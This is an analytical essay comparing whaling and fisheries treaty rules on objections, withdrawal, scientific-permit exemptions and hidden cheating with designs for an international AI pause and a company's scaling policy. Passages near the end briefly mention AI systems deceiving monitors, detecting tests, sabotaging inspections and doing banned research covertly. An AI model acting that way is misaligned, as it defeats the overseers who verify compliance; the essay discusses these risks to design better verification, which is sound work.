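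Under Article XI, a government can leave only on 30 June, and it must give notice by 1 January of the same year. Japan gave notice in December 2018 and left six months later. If it had waited until 2 January, it would have had to stay for almost another 18 months. Any other member then has a month from receiving the notice to announce that it will leave on the same day so, as with objections, no government has to follow the rules for longer than a rival that is leaving.

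Japan's catch fell after it left the Commission. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, its research hunts killed roughly 550 whales a year in their final seasons, while its commercial hunt killed between 270 and 307 a year from 2020 to 2023. Japan also stopped whaling in the Antarctic. Leaving the Commission doesn't fully explain these changes, since few people in Japan were buying whale meat and other governments had brought legal challenges against hunts on the high seas. Still, the figures suggest that a state that leaves won't necessarily hunt without restraint.

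The Commission lost the chance to examine Japan's plans. In 2024 Japan added fin whales to its hunt, and the campaign groups complain that it did not mention this to the Commission's scientists when they met that May. There was no agreed estimate of how many fin whales live in the North Pacific.

### Turbot and the *Estai*

A government that objects to a limit can set its own, which may be far higher. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), the RFMO for the waters off eastern Canada, set quotas for cod and other fish. After Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986 with their large distant-water fleets, the Community repeatedly objected to these quotas and gave its ships much larger ones.

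The worst dispute was over Greenland halibut, which Canadians call turbot. For 1995 NAFO set a catch limit of 27,000 tonnes and gave 16,300 to Canada and 3,400 to the European Union, although Spanish and Portuguese ships had been taking most of the catch. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes, more than five times its share. If everyone else had caught their full quotas too, the catch would have been 56% above the limit.

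On 9 March 1995 Canadian officers chased the Spanish trawler *Estai* in international waters, fired warning shots, and seized it. Canada also accused the crew of using illegal nets, but the main dispute was over a quota that NAFO's rules allowed the EU to reject. Spain took Canada to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction. Canada and the EU had already settled in April 1995, with a deal that gave the EU a larger share than NAFO had voted to give it and put an observer on every ship.

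According to FAO's review, objection procedures prevent disputes but dilute the rules. The *Estai* affair suggests that they can also fail to prevent disputes. The EU's objection settled whether NAFO's quota legally bound European ships, but the fish were no more plentiful and Canada still had an incentive to stop the EU from taking them. The EU also ended up better off, which must have encouraged other governments to object.

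### Making an objector explain itself

Newer fisheries bodies have made objecting harder. Schatz compares the rules of high-seas fisheries bodies, nine of which allow objections.

| Body | Must give reasons | Must adopt an alternative measure | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic tunas; Indian Ocean tunas; North-East Atlantic; Antarctic | No | No | None |
| Mediterranean | Yes | No | None |
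| South East Atlantic | Yes | Suggested | Optional expert panel |
| Northwest Atlantic (since 2017) | Yes | Yes | Optional panel, not binding |
| North Pacific | Yes | Yes | The commission decides, with outside experts |
| South Pacific | Yes | Yes | Automatic panel |

The whaling convention would belong in the top row. The North-East Atlantic fisheries body also belongs there. Its members voted to cap Russia's mackerel catch in international waters, but its rules give a member 50 days to reject such a cap without giving a reason.

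Members of the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation can object to a decision only on the grounds that it unjustifiably discriminates against them or conflicts with the law the organization works under. The objecting member must adopt an alternative measure with an equivalent effect, and a panel then reviews both the objection and the alternative. Schatz argues that without such a review, the duties to explain an objection and offer an equivalent measure are little more than a formality.

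The first two panels reached opposite conclusions about discrimination. In 2013 Russia objected to a decision that gave it no share of the jack mackerel catch. The panel agreed that this was unjustified discrimination but did not accept the quota Russia had set for itself. It recommended that Russia fish only if the other members were going to leave part of the total catch limit unused. In 2018 Ecuador objected that its share was too small, and the panel found no unjustified discrimination. Two cases prove little, but in both the panel protected the total catch limit, and a government with a fair complaint got a hearing without first having to overfish.

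### Do opt-outs hollow out the rules?

Most legal scholars who have written on the subject think that unrestricted objections undermine the rules, according to Schatz, who wants such objections abolished. His article grew out of a legal opinion that a fisheries trust commissioned. The experience of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission is strong evidence for his position. Its members have objected to successive plans for yellowfin tuna, and because an objector to a new rule usually remains under the old one, three sets of rules for the same fish now apply to different members.

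In the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, objections can even cancel a rule for every member. In February 2023, the members voted 16 to 7 to restrict drifting rafts that attract tuna. Opponents had needed eight of the 23 votes cast to block the rule, but the objection procedure gave them a second chance. Eleven members then objected, including some that had no fleets using the rafts. Under the commission's treaty, a measure lapses for all members if more than a third object, and 11 of the 30 members was just enough. This was the first time any regional fisheries management organization had lost a measure this way.

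The case for opt-outs is that they make strict rules possible. Half of the 16 bodies that Schatz examines decide by consensus, so one unwilling member can block or weaken a rule. The other half can outvote a minority on at least some questions, and nearly all of these let the minority opt out by objecting. If the Commission had needed consensus, any of the seven governments that voted against the whaling moratorium could have stopped it. Instead, the moratorium applied to most members within months, and the objectors stayed in the Commission to argue.

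The whaling record partly supports this defense. Norway kept its exemption and is still a member, while Japan gave up its exemption and eventually left. But Norway hasn't stopped whaling, so its membership helps whales mostly indirectly, through shared data and the Commission's formula. The defense is weaker for fishing. Schatz points out that states in the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement may fish a regulated stock on the high seas only if they join the RFMO or accept its rules. If those states leave the RFMO, they must still follow its rules or stop fishing the stock, so a treaty doesn't need to offer an easy opt-out to keep them.

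The whaling moratorium survived four objections because dozens of other governments accepted it. An AI agreement would have far fewer essential members. If the United States or China rejected a cap on training compute, the other would have little reason to comply, so an unrestricted right to object would in effect let either country cancel the treaty.

A member that objects to a new limit and keeps the old one would also gain more in AI than in fishing or whaling. Suppose the parties lower a ceiling of 10^24 operations to 3.5 × 10^23 after a year, to offset better training methods, and one member objects and keeps the old ceiling. If methods improve at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the old ceiling now allows almost three times as much effective training as it did a year before. Each further cut that the member rejects would widen the gap between it and the others. A South Pacific-style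 rule would suit this case better. A member that could not accept the new ceiling might offer to do fewer large training runs instead, and a technical panel would judge whether that slowed its progress as much.

### Leaving an AI treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives members no right to object. A council that starts with only the United States and China can amend the treaty by consensus, and its amendments take effect for everyone. A member that can't accept an amendment has to leave.

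Members can leave the treaty, but under strict conditions. The treaty has no end date. A member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events," a phrase common in arms treaties, have jeopardized its supreme interests, and it must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, while inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. After leaving, it can still face cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

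A whaling state that left the Commission kept its ships, but a state that left this treaty would lose the data centers that run its ordinary, permitted AI services as well as its ability to train new models. That might well deter a small country from leaving. But it is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its AI industry to leave lawfully. A great power that wanted to get out would more likely keep its chips and dare the other to act.

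Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue nuclear weapons, and that sanctions did not stop it. They suggest, among other measures, that the United States and China install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. This could enforce an AI treaty without a war, but it would give each government's main rival the power to wreck an industry during any unrelated crisis.

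Finke comes to the subject from the opposite direction. He surveyed how arms-control and environmental treaties end, and several of them appear here with the AI proposals:

| Agreement | Notice before leaving |
|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months |
| Whaling convention | 6 to 18 months, depending on the date |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 1 year |
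| Scher draft | 1 year |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years |

Finke bases his four-month notice period on the time it takes to build a data center. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has lagged far behind, then acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. If members can leave within four months, they are free to train larger models by the time the outsider is ready. If they had to give a year's notice, they would remain bound by the limit for another eight months while the outsider caught up. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

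Finke worries about an outsider overtaking the members, while Scher and colleagues worry about a member that leaves. A short notice period reduces the first danger but increases the second, because a member that wants to race has to wait only four months, and its rivals have only that long to respond. The departing member could spend those months preparing its training run, since a cap on training would leave it with all the data centers it uses to run existing models. If the treaty has a good way to track chips everywhere, the longer period looks safer, because members would have advance warning of an outsider's data center. Finke's case for a short period depends on members having no reliable way to get that warning.

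Article XV of the Scher draft, the withdrawal article, also lacks the whaling convention's provision that lets other members follow a departing member and leave on the same date. If China gave notice on 1 March and the United States took a month to decide to follow, the treaty would bind the United States for a month longer than China. Neither government would like that risk, and adding one sentence to the article could remove it.

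### Deciding when a pause is over

A treaty also needs terms for ending once it has achieved its purpose, but none of the treaties in Finke's survey has them. For an AI cap, Finke calls such terms "relaxation conditions", because the parties could raise the limit step by step instead of abolishing it.

He considers several conditions for ending the pause. Members could ask a council of experts whether the danger has fallen far enough, but governments may be reluctant to hand over that decision. They could require an AI system that withstands a fixed amount of determined attack, which is easier to check but covers only one kind of risk. They could wait for a period with few AI-related accidents, but a government that wanted to prolong the pause could cause accidents itself. A good record with weak models is also little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

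Finke recommends putting the limits in place first, because nobody can yet write good conditions for relaxing them. A new organization would spend the next five years working out those conditions, which would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

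The whaling moratorium set a date for reconsidering its zero catch limits but never said what finding would raise them, so whaling states came to see a temporary halt as a permanent one. A company or country that expected the same of an AI pause would be foolish to sign. Finke's plan may instead be too easy to end. Lifting the moratorium takes a three-quarters majority, but under his plan a government that wants to resume the race may only have to reject every proposed condition, refuse to extend the treaty, and wait for the five years to run out. A known end date also weakens restraint beforehand, for the same reason that two fleets cheat when they know which season is their last. Finke himself expects developers to spend the final stretch preparing to speed up.

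Extending the pause automatically unless the parties agree to end it would reduce both problems. But a single member could then keep the pause going indefinitely, so governments would need a stronger right to withdraw.

### Anthropic's private opt-out

Companies can attach similar conditions to promises about their own conduct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the company's earlier commitment to pause with an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, keeps these commitments. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

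| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs |
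| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The second promise is a form of conditional cooperation that resembles the strategy that kept the two fleets to their quotas. The table leaves out the case in which Anthropic has a close competitor that is careless. Racing is most dangerous in that case, but the policy does not commit Anthropic to a delay, although the company says it would "strongly consider" one. A single careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise, much as one objection can set off others in a fisheries body.

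A government that objects has to notify the other treaty members, so they know its position. Anthropic, by contrast, judges for itself whether it is in the lead and how safe its competitors are, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure. It can also rewrite the conditions. Between February and July 2026 it issued five versions of the policy and changed its definition of the automated-research threshold twice. The board has to approve each new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, but Anthropic need not give any public notice before the day a version takes effect.

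A company could fix much of this on its own by promising 90 days' public notice before it weakened a commitment and letting an outside panel decide whether a competitor's conduct justified going ahead. Anthropic already plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right.

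## Exemptions that swallow the rule: scientific whaling

Article VIII of the whaling convention gives governments a way round a limit that involves neither objecting nor leaving. A member can accept the moratorium and still license its whalers to kill whales for research. The article, which the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) quotes, works as follows:

- Any member government may give any of its nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research."
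- The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions as it "thinks fit."
- Whaling under the permit is exempt from the rest of the convention, including catch limits and sanctuaries.
- The government must report each permit to the Commission at once.
- The permit holder must process the carcasses as far as practicable, and the government decides what happens to the proceeds.

The Schedule also requires a government to show a proposed permit to the Commission's Scientific Committee in time for the committee to comment. The government must give the comments due consideration but does not have to follow them.

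In the 31 years before the moratorium, Japan killed 840 whales under special permits, or about 27 a year, according to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*. Between 1987 and 2019 it killed 17,637, according to Statista, or roughly 550 a year. The article's wording did not change, but the moratorium made the permits far more valuable.

Other countries used scientific permits too. South Korean whalers killed 69 minke whales under permits in 1986, and Norwegians killed 289 between 1988 and 1994. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that Iceland killed about 90 whales a year from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, although the Commission had resolved that they should be mainly for local consumption.

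### Japan's research hunts

Japan began its first Antarctic research program, JARPA, in the 1987/88 season, right after its last commercial season there. Australia later quoted a Japanese official who had said in 1983 that the goal was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that Australia had taken the remark out of context. It said it wanted to start collecting data as soon as possible because supporters of the moratorium had justified the ban by the lack of good data on whale stocks.

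JARPA's planners first proposed killing 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. They dropped the sperm whales and cut the number of minkes to 300, then raised it to 400 in 1995. One of the program's aims was to estimate natural mortality, the chance that a whale dies of natural causes in a given year.

A second program, JARPA II, followed in 2005. Its researchers wanted to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition among whale species, track changes in the stocks and improve the way the Commission would set minke catch limits. The plan called for 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a season, with 10% leeway on the minkes. A third program, NEWREP-A, replaced it after Japan lost in court. The IWC's catch table gives these totals, nearly all of them minkes:

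| Program | Antarctic seasons | Whales killed | Average per season |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA | 1987/88 to 2004/05 | 6,816 | 379 |
| JARPA II | 2005/06 to 2013/14 | 3,911 | 435 |
| NEWREP-A | 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 1,337 | 334 |

Research hunts in the North Pacific and along Japan's coast killed another 5,573 whales.

These numbers are large for research but small compared with the commercial hunt before it. Japanese whalers took 1,941 minkes in the Antarctic in 1986/87, the last commercial season, and 273 the next season under the first research permits. Even in 2005/06, the biggest research season, they took 866 whales, less than half the last commercial catch. The exemption therefore undid only part of the moratorium's effect.

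The institute that ran the hunts received government subsidies and sold the meat to help pay for its research. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the Antarctic program "was necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". He added that people prize the meat for its flavor as sashimi.

JARPA II produced few scientific results for the number of whales it killed. By the time of the court case, its whalers had killed about 3,600 minkes, and Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers. Together, those papers used data from nine whales, and they did not address the program's aims. Japan argued that it was too early to judge, because the Scientific Committee had not yet held its first periodic review.

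### How researchers arrived at 850 whales

The planners calculated how many whales they would need for each research question, then picked a total that would serve most of them. One question was whether the share of mature females that were pregnant was falling. If the share started at 90%, they would need this many whales a year:

| Yearly fall to be detected | Six-year study | Twelve-year study |
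|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

Doubling the length of the study cuts the number of whales killed each year to about an eighth. The total change over the study becomes twice as large, so researchers need about a quarter as many whales to detect it, and they can spread those kills over twice as many years.

The planners chose six years and a fall of 1% to 1.5% for minkes, which required a sample of 663 to 1,617 whales. They chose twelve years for fin and humpback whales. If they had also used twelve years for minkes, they would have needed only 87 to 213 whales for this question.

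Australia did not dispute the equation, but argued that Japan had first decided to kill about 850 minkes and then picked inputs that produced that number. The judges found that Japan had hardly explained these choices in its plan, and that they kept leading to a total of about 850. A government that wants a large catch can justify one by asking for more precision or a faster answer, without falsifying any science.

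### Australia's claim and the court's test

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in May 2010. It claimed that JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise and violated the zero catch limits, the Southern Ocean sanctuary, and a ban on using factory ships to hunt whales other than minkes. Australian scientists had developed ways to study whales without killing them, including satellite tags, small tissue samples, photographs and acoustic tracking, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling*.

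New Zealand joined the case to argue about the treaty's meaning. In its written observations, it said that Article VIII was part of a system of collective regulation, so a government could not use it to escape that system (New Zealand, 2013). It also said that the number of whales killed had to be necessary for the research and proportionate to it.

Japan answered that Article VIII gave the decision to the government issuing the permit. But Japan (2013) accepted that a court could review permits and that catches must be no higher than the government believes the research needs. At first, Japan wanted the judges to intervene only if a decision was arbitrary, clearly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted that a decision must be objectively reasonable.

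The International Court of Justice asked whether the program involved scientific research and whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research, meaning that the program's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. Under this test the judges did not have to define science, decide whether the aims were worthwhile or establish what officials secretly wanted. They accepted that Japan could sell the meat, but not that it could raise money by killing more whales than the research reasonably needed.

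JARPA II passed the first part and failed the second. The main facts against it were these:

- Its aims and methods overlapped heavily with JARPA's, which made it hard to explain why the minke target had doubled.
- Japan started it before the Scientific Committee had finished reviewing JARPA. Citing this, 63 of the committee's participants declined to review the new plan.
- Japan's own calculations called for at least 131 fin and 131 humpback whales a year to answer one question, but the plan set 50 of each. The main ship could not haul the larger fin whales aboard.
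- Japan produced no evidence that it had studied whether other methods could replace some of the killing.
- In seven seasons the whalers killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and after the first season they never reached the minke target. Japan changed neither the aims nor the targets.

Japan blamed the minke shortfall on a ship fire and sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The judges thought sabotage could explain part of it, but noted that catches had already fallen to 505 and 551 before the incidents Japan described. Japan also argued that the smaller catches still gave useful results. That hurt its case, because if 450 minkes a year were enough, it was hard to see why the plan needed 850.

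On 31 March 2014 the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits did not fall within Article VIII, and ordered Japan to revoke them and grant no more for JARPA II. It also found, by 13 votes to 3, that Japan had properly submitted its plan for scientific review. That review had followed the agreed procedure but had not stopped a program the court found unlawful.

### The case for Japan

The governments of 1946 almost certainly expected whaling to continue. The convention's preamble gives its purpose as conserving whales to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Judge Owada, a Japanese member of the court who dissented, pointed out that the treaty never mentions a permanent ban. Japan complained that countries with no whaling industry had joined later and tried to change the treaty's purpose without amending it.

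Lethal sampling also had some scientific value. Researchers estimate a minke's age from its ear plugs and study its diet from its stomach contents, and Australia and Japan agreed that researchers can't examine stomachs or other internal organs without killing the whale. Japan said that in 2010 the Scientific Committee accepted an estimate of natural mortality based on JARPA's data. Australia did not claim that the planned catches would harm the minke stock.

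These arguments support some lethal research, and the court agreed that lethal methods were not unreasonable in themselves, but the arguments do little to justify killing 850 minkes a year. Owada's better objection was that the judges should presume good faith and make Australia show that the program was unreasonable, whereas the majority expected Japan to explain its numbers. Owada's rule would protect honest researchers from hostile governments. But the people who choose a program's numbers hold most of the evidence about how they chose them, so his rule would also make an abused exemption very hard to challenge.

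### After the judgment

Japan sent no whalers to the Antarctic in 2014/15. It then issued permits for NEWREP-A, under which its whalers killed 333 to 335 minkes each season. That was far below JARPA II's target of 850, but well above the average of about 200 whales killed per season in JARPA II's last four seasons.

The Commission tried to turn the court's reasoning into a regular procedure. In a 2014 resolution, it told the Scientific Committee to assess whether each program's sample sizes were reasonable and whether other methods could replace the killing. At the next meeting, in 2016, a speaker complained that Japan had issued the NEWREP-A permits before the Commission could consider them, according to Reuters' *International watchdog votes to tighten rules on scientific whaling* (2016). IWC's *Resolution 2016-2* (2016) was meant to give the Commission time to make recommendations before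 a government issued a permit. It passed by 34 votes to 17 with 10 abstentions, according to a Commission statement reprinted by North Coast Voices (2016), and created a standing group to consider the scientists' reports. Members split into their usual camps for and against whaling, according to Le Roux's *World body moves to curtail Japan's 'science' whaling* (2016).

The Commission could review scientific permits and make recommendations, but Japan could still issue its own permits. The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* overstated the change when it reported that a Commission body would issue permits in future. A three-quarters majority can amend the convention's Schedule but not its fixed articles, which include Article VIII. Australia had tried and failed to get the article revised, and New Zealand had proposed an amending protocol in 2005.

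Japan ended its Antarctic hunt when it left the Commission in 2019 and turned to open commercial whaling in its own waters. Only members can use Article VIII, so by leaving, Japan also lost its legal basis for hunting in the Antarctic. The end of the hunt therefore does not by itself show that Japan had no further use for the science once it could sell whales openly.

### Why the exemption was easy to exploit

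The government that wanted the whales also issued the permits, and no rule capped how many whales it could allow, so Japan could more than double its minke target in 2005 without anyone's consent. The institute could sell the meat, so a larger sample brought in more money. A 2007 paper that Japan gave the court described lethal methods as more desirable because they could recover some of the cost of research.

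The review that could stop a program came very late. JARPA II ran for nine seasons before a court ordered it to end. Japan reported its permits and catches, so other governments knew almost immediately what it was doing, but they could not agree on whether it was a violation.

A numerical limit would have been the simplest fix. If the convention had allowed each member 50 research whales a year, Japan's average catch before the moratorium would have been well under the limit, and the catch of 866 in 2005/06 would have been a clear violation, without experts having to argue about the whales' ear plugs. A low limit would also have blocked some worthwhile studies and might have driven Japan out of the Commission sooner.

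### Exemptions in an AI agreement

Governments negotiating an AI pause would probably want to exempt some work. Four exemptions seem likely, and each shares some of Article VIII's weaknesses.

| Exempt activity | Who would approve it | Limit on the total | Useful by-product | When others could review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | The developer or its government, unless the treaty creates a joint panel | None, unless negotiated | Stronger models and better training methods | Beforehand, if developers must register their plans |
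| Military projects | The government running them | None | The forbidden capability itself | Possibly never |
| Running existing models | Nobody | The supply of chips | Revenue, and AI labor for research | Continuously, on monitored chips |
| Training below a threshold | Nobody | A limit on each run, but not on the number of runs | Methods that also work in larger runs | Depends on how small a run inspectors monitor |

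In an AI agreement, the closest parallel to scientific whaling would be an exemption for safety research. A developer might say that it can study a danger only by training a model above the limit, just as Japan said that it could study a whale's diet only by killing the whale. Sometimes the developer would be right. Amodei has argued that researchers in 2023 could learn little about later models from the weak ones they had. During a pause, developers could use the same reasoning to ask to train a stronger model.

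An AI treaty could apply the court's test before the work begins. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, to learn whether larger models are better at deceiving their monitors. A joint panel could ask why a model under the ceiling wouldn't do, how large a difference the researchers hope to detect and what they would lose by using half as much compute. It could also forbid the company to sell the model or use it for other work, and require the company to delete it afterwards. The researchers would still remember how they trained it, so it would also be wise to cap the total compute used under such permits. The main risk is that a rival government would use its seat to block useful safety work.

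A military exemption in an AI agreement would be worse than Article VIII of the whaling convention, because other governments could at least see Japan's permits and count its whales. Negotiators don't have to grant one. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, may demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, and that state may not refuse. No member has used that power, so nobody knows whether a great power would open a secret military site.

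Permission to run existing models could become a loophole once those models can do AI research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, would let companies keep serving existing models, but warns that a capable model could work through banned research ideas and write the code to test them. Chips that answer customers' questions in the morning could do banned research in the afternoon. Anthropic distinguishes between the same two uses by waiting 14 days before using a new model for research.

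Exempting small training runs creates a similar problem. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Peter Barnett of the new methods behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10^21 operations in total. Eight H100s running at 40% of their full speed would perform that many in under four days. The draft treaty leaves training runs unrestricted below ten times that number of operations, which is why it restricts research as well as compute. However, many ideas that do well in small tests fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes enough compute for inspectors to notice.

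### Telling permitted research from forbidden research

Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research, but he leaves open what research a treaty should forbid. The whaling case suggests this is a large gap. The judges agreed that JARPA II was broadly scientific but still ruled it unlawful, because the scale of the killing did not fit the aims. An inspector who sees a safety team training a model would need to know what question the team is asking and how large a model it needs to answer that question.

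For companies that declare their work, Scher favors automated checks. An AI system would read a company's code and flag things like a new training algorithm, without showing the company's secrets to human inspectors. Other software would monitor what people ask existing models to do. Many companies already screen for prohibited uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the screening covers every chip, or that users haven't disguised their requests. The AI reviewer could also make mistakes, be tricked or even sabotage the inspection.

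These checks would be better at finding new methods than at judging why someone wants them. Scher's proposal for companies to register research plans in advance would help inspectors judge the purpose. A company that departed from its plan could not easily claim an honest mistake, and inspectors could compare the plan with the work, as the judges compared Japan's targets with its catches. But Japan also submitted its plans in advance, and registration restrains a developer only if somebody has the power to refuse permission.

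Inspectors could also work inside the companies full-time, as regulators have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Outside evaluators could test models for gains that a company's declared work doesn't explain. Scher considers such tests only a reason to investigate further, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Scher worries most about research that no one would submit for a permit. A government could run experiments in a small secret data center, then apply the results in larger ones. Inspectors could review the code for large training runs to stop it from using the new methods on monitored chips, but not on hidden ones. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

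He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective at finding secret projects. Probably no more than tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier today, so governments would know roughly whom to watch. That would change if AI systems came to do nearly all the research, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any human experts, and few people inside it could report it.

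## Cheating on quotas and how it was found

Governments that objected to a limit or issued research permits did so openly, so their rivals could respond. Those who cheat secretly benefit from everyone else's restraint until they are discovered. Soviet whalers, Japanese sperm whalers and the fleets that caught southern bluefin tuna all exceeded limits while their governments reported that they had complied. In each case, others suspected cheating early, but establishing it took about 15 to 50 years.

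### The Soviet whaling fleets

Soviet whalers killed an estimated 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them out of their official reports, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*. The illegal hunt began in 1948, the year the whaling convention came into force. The largest gaps are in the Antarctic figures for 1946 to 1986:

| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
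| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

Officials reported more fin whales than the fleets had killed, probably because they needed legal catches to account for all the oil and meat. These invented catches make the overall gap between reported and actual catches look smaller than it was. For the species that the Soviet Union under-reported, the combined reported catch in the Antarctic and the North Pacific was about 190,000 whales too low.

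Economic planning gave the Soviet fleets a motive to cheat. The state set each fleet a target in tonnes of whale. Crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting it and 60% for beating it by a fifth, and planners often set the next year's target at the fleet's last catch. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) gives the example of the *Sovetskaya Rossiya*, which had a target of 128,500 tonnes in 1961–62, caught 141,939, and was then given a target of 138,150. The planners counted raw weight, so a rotten carcass that the crew threw overboard counted as much toward the target as a fresh one.

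Crews could hardly meet these targets legally. In 1966, inspectors on another factory ship, the *Dalniy Vostok*, recorded that 73% of its catch was illegal, and the fleet still fell short of its plan. According to Clapham and Ivashchenko's *A Whale of a Deception*, when the biologist Yuri Mikhalev warned the fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov, that there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, Ishkov replied, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job!"

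Every factory ship carried a national inspector, as the international rules required. But the ministry in charge of whaling appointed and paid the inspectors, who also received the production bonuses. A 1967 inspection report described the inspectors' main task as helping to fulfill the plan while reducing violations. Some did try to stop illegal hunting. In 1968 an inspector cabled Moscow that his fleet was killing bowheads, a protected species, and asked the captain to leave the area. The captain continued for two weeks until the ministry ordered him to stop. The same inspector's report listed 869 illegally caught whales and 91 fines. The 21 people fined paid an average of about $176 each.

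The fleets kept accurate records for Soviet scientists and planners, and the government sent a falsified version to the international statistics bureau. Revealing the true figures was a crime.

Soviet cheating hurt whalers from other countries. In two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks south of Australia and New Zealand. Shore stations in both countries then ran out of humpbacks and closed. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of female sperm whales and reported many of them as males. These false reports led the Whaling Commission to believe that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 meters to 9.2 to encourage them to hunt females, which were already badly depleted.

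### Decades of suspicion

By the early 1950s, rival whalers were complaining about Soviet cheating. A prominent British whaler, H. K. Salvesen, tried and failed to organize a boycott of the Commission's 1954 meeting in Moscow. Around 1960, when other countries were talking about cutting back, the Soviet Union doubled its Antarctic fleets from two to four while promising to take only 20% of the total catch.

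Physical evidence followed in 1962. A British research program had been firing numbered steel tags into whales so that whalers could return them after a kill. Soviet officials returned two tags that they said came from a sperm whale and a fin whale, but the program's records showed that both had gone into humpbacks. The Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough calculated that humpbacks were dying much faster than the known catches could explain. In 1965 he published his conclusion that somebody was killing large numbers illegally, citing the two tags as evidence. He did not name the country, and nobody at the Commission followed up on his finding.

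Norwegian whaling companies and officials discussed Soviet cheating in 1960 but did not raise it at the Commission, because they feared that the Soviet Union would leave and no agreement would be possible. The Commission also had no procedure for reporting another country's violations. Governments reported only their own.

In 1954 Norway proposed putting international observers on factory ships, but they did not start work until 1972. Soviet delegates first refused to discuss the plan while some whaling countries were outside the convention. When those countries returned, the delegates wanted to wait until all five Antarctic whaling nations had ratified their deal on quota shares, and after that they wanted a larger share. At one point they said they would accept observers only from communist countries. Japan often helped delay the plan. In each of the last four seasons before the observers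 arrived, the three Soviet Antarctic fleets killed more than 2,100 blue whale units against a combined quota of less than 1,000.

Large-scale illegal whaling stopped once observers were on board, but some cheating continued. The Soviet Union and Japan placed observers on each other's ships, and Japan was buying Soviet whale meat at the time. Some observers knowingly let crews record three small whales as two larger ones, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. Crews distracted others with vodka, and even an honest observer could not watch the deck 24 hours a day. In the first year of the observer scheme, Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales.

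The whole campaign came to light because of a chance conversation. In 1992 a South African biologist, Peter Best, complained that he had too few fetuses to study pregnancy in southern right whales, a species protected since 1935. An American colleague, Robert Brownell, mentioned this to the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov, who offered data on several hundred fetuses. The Soviet Union had by then dissolved, and Yablokov was advising President Boris Yeltsin. In late 1993 Yablokov told a conference in Texas what the fleets had done.

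Other insiders supplied the evidence. Dmitri Tormosov, a biologist who had also worked as an inspector, secretly kept more than 57,000 individual catch records that the rules required him to destroy. Ivashchenko and colleagues describe them as a complete record of one fleet's 15 years of whaling.

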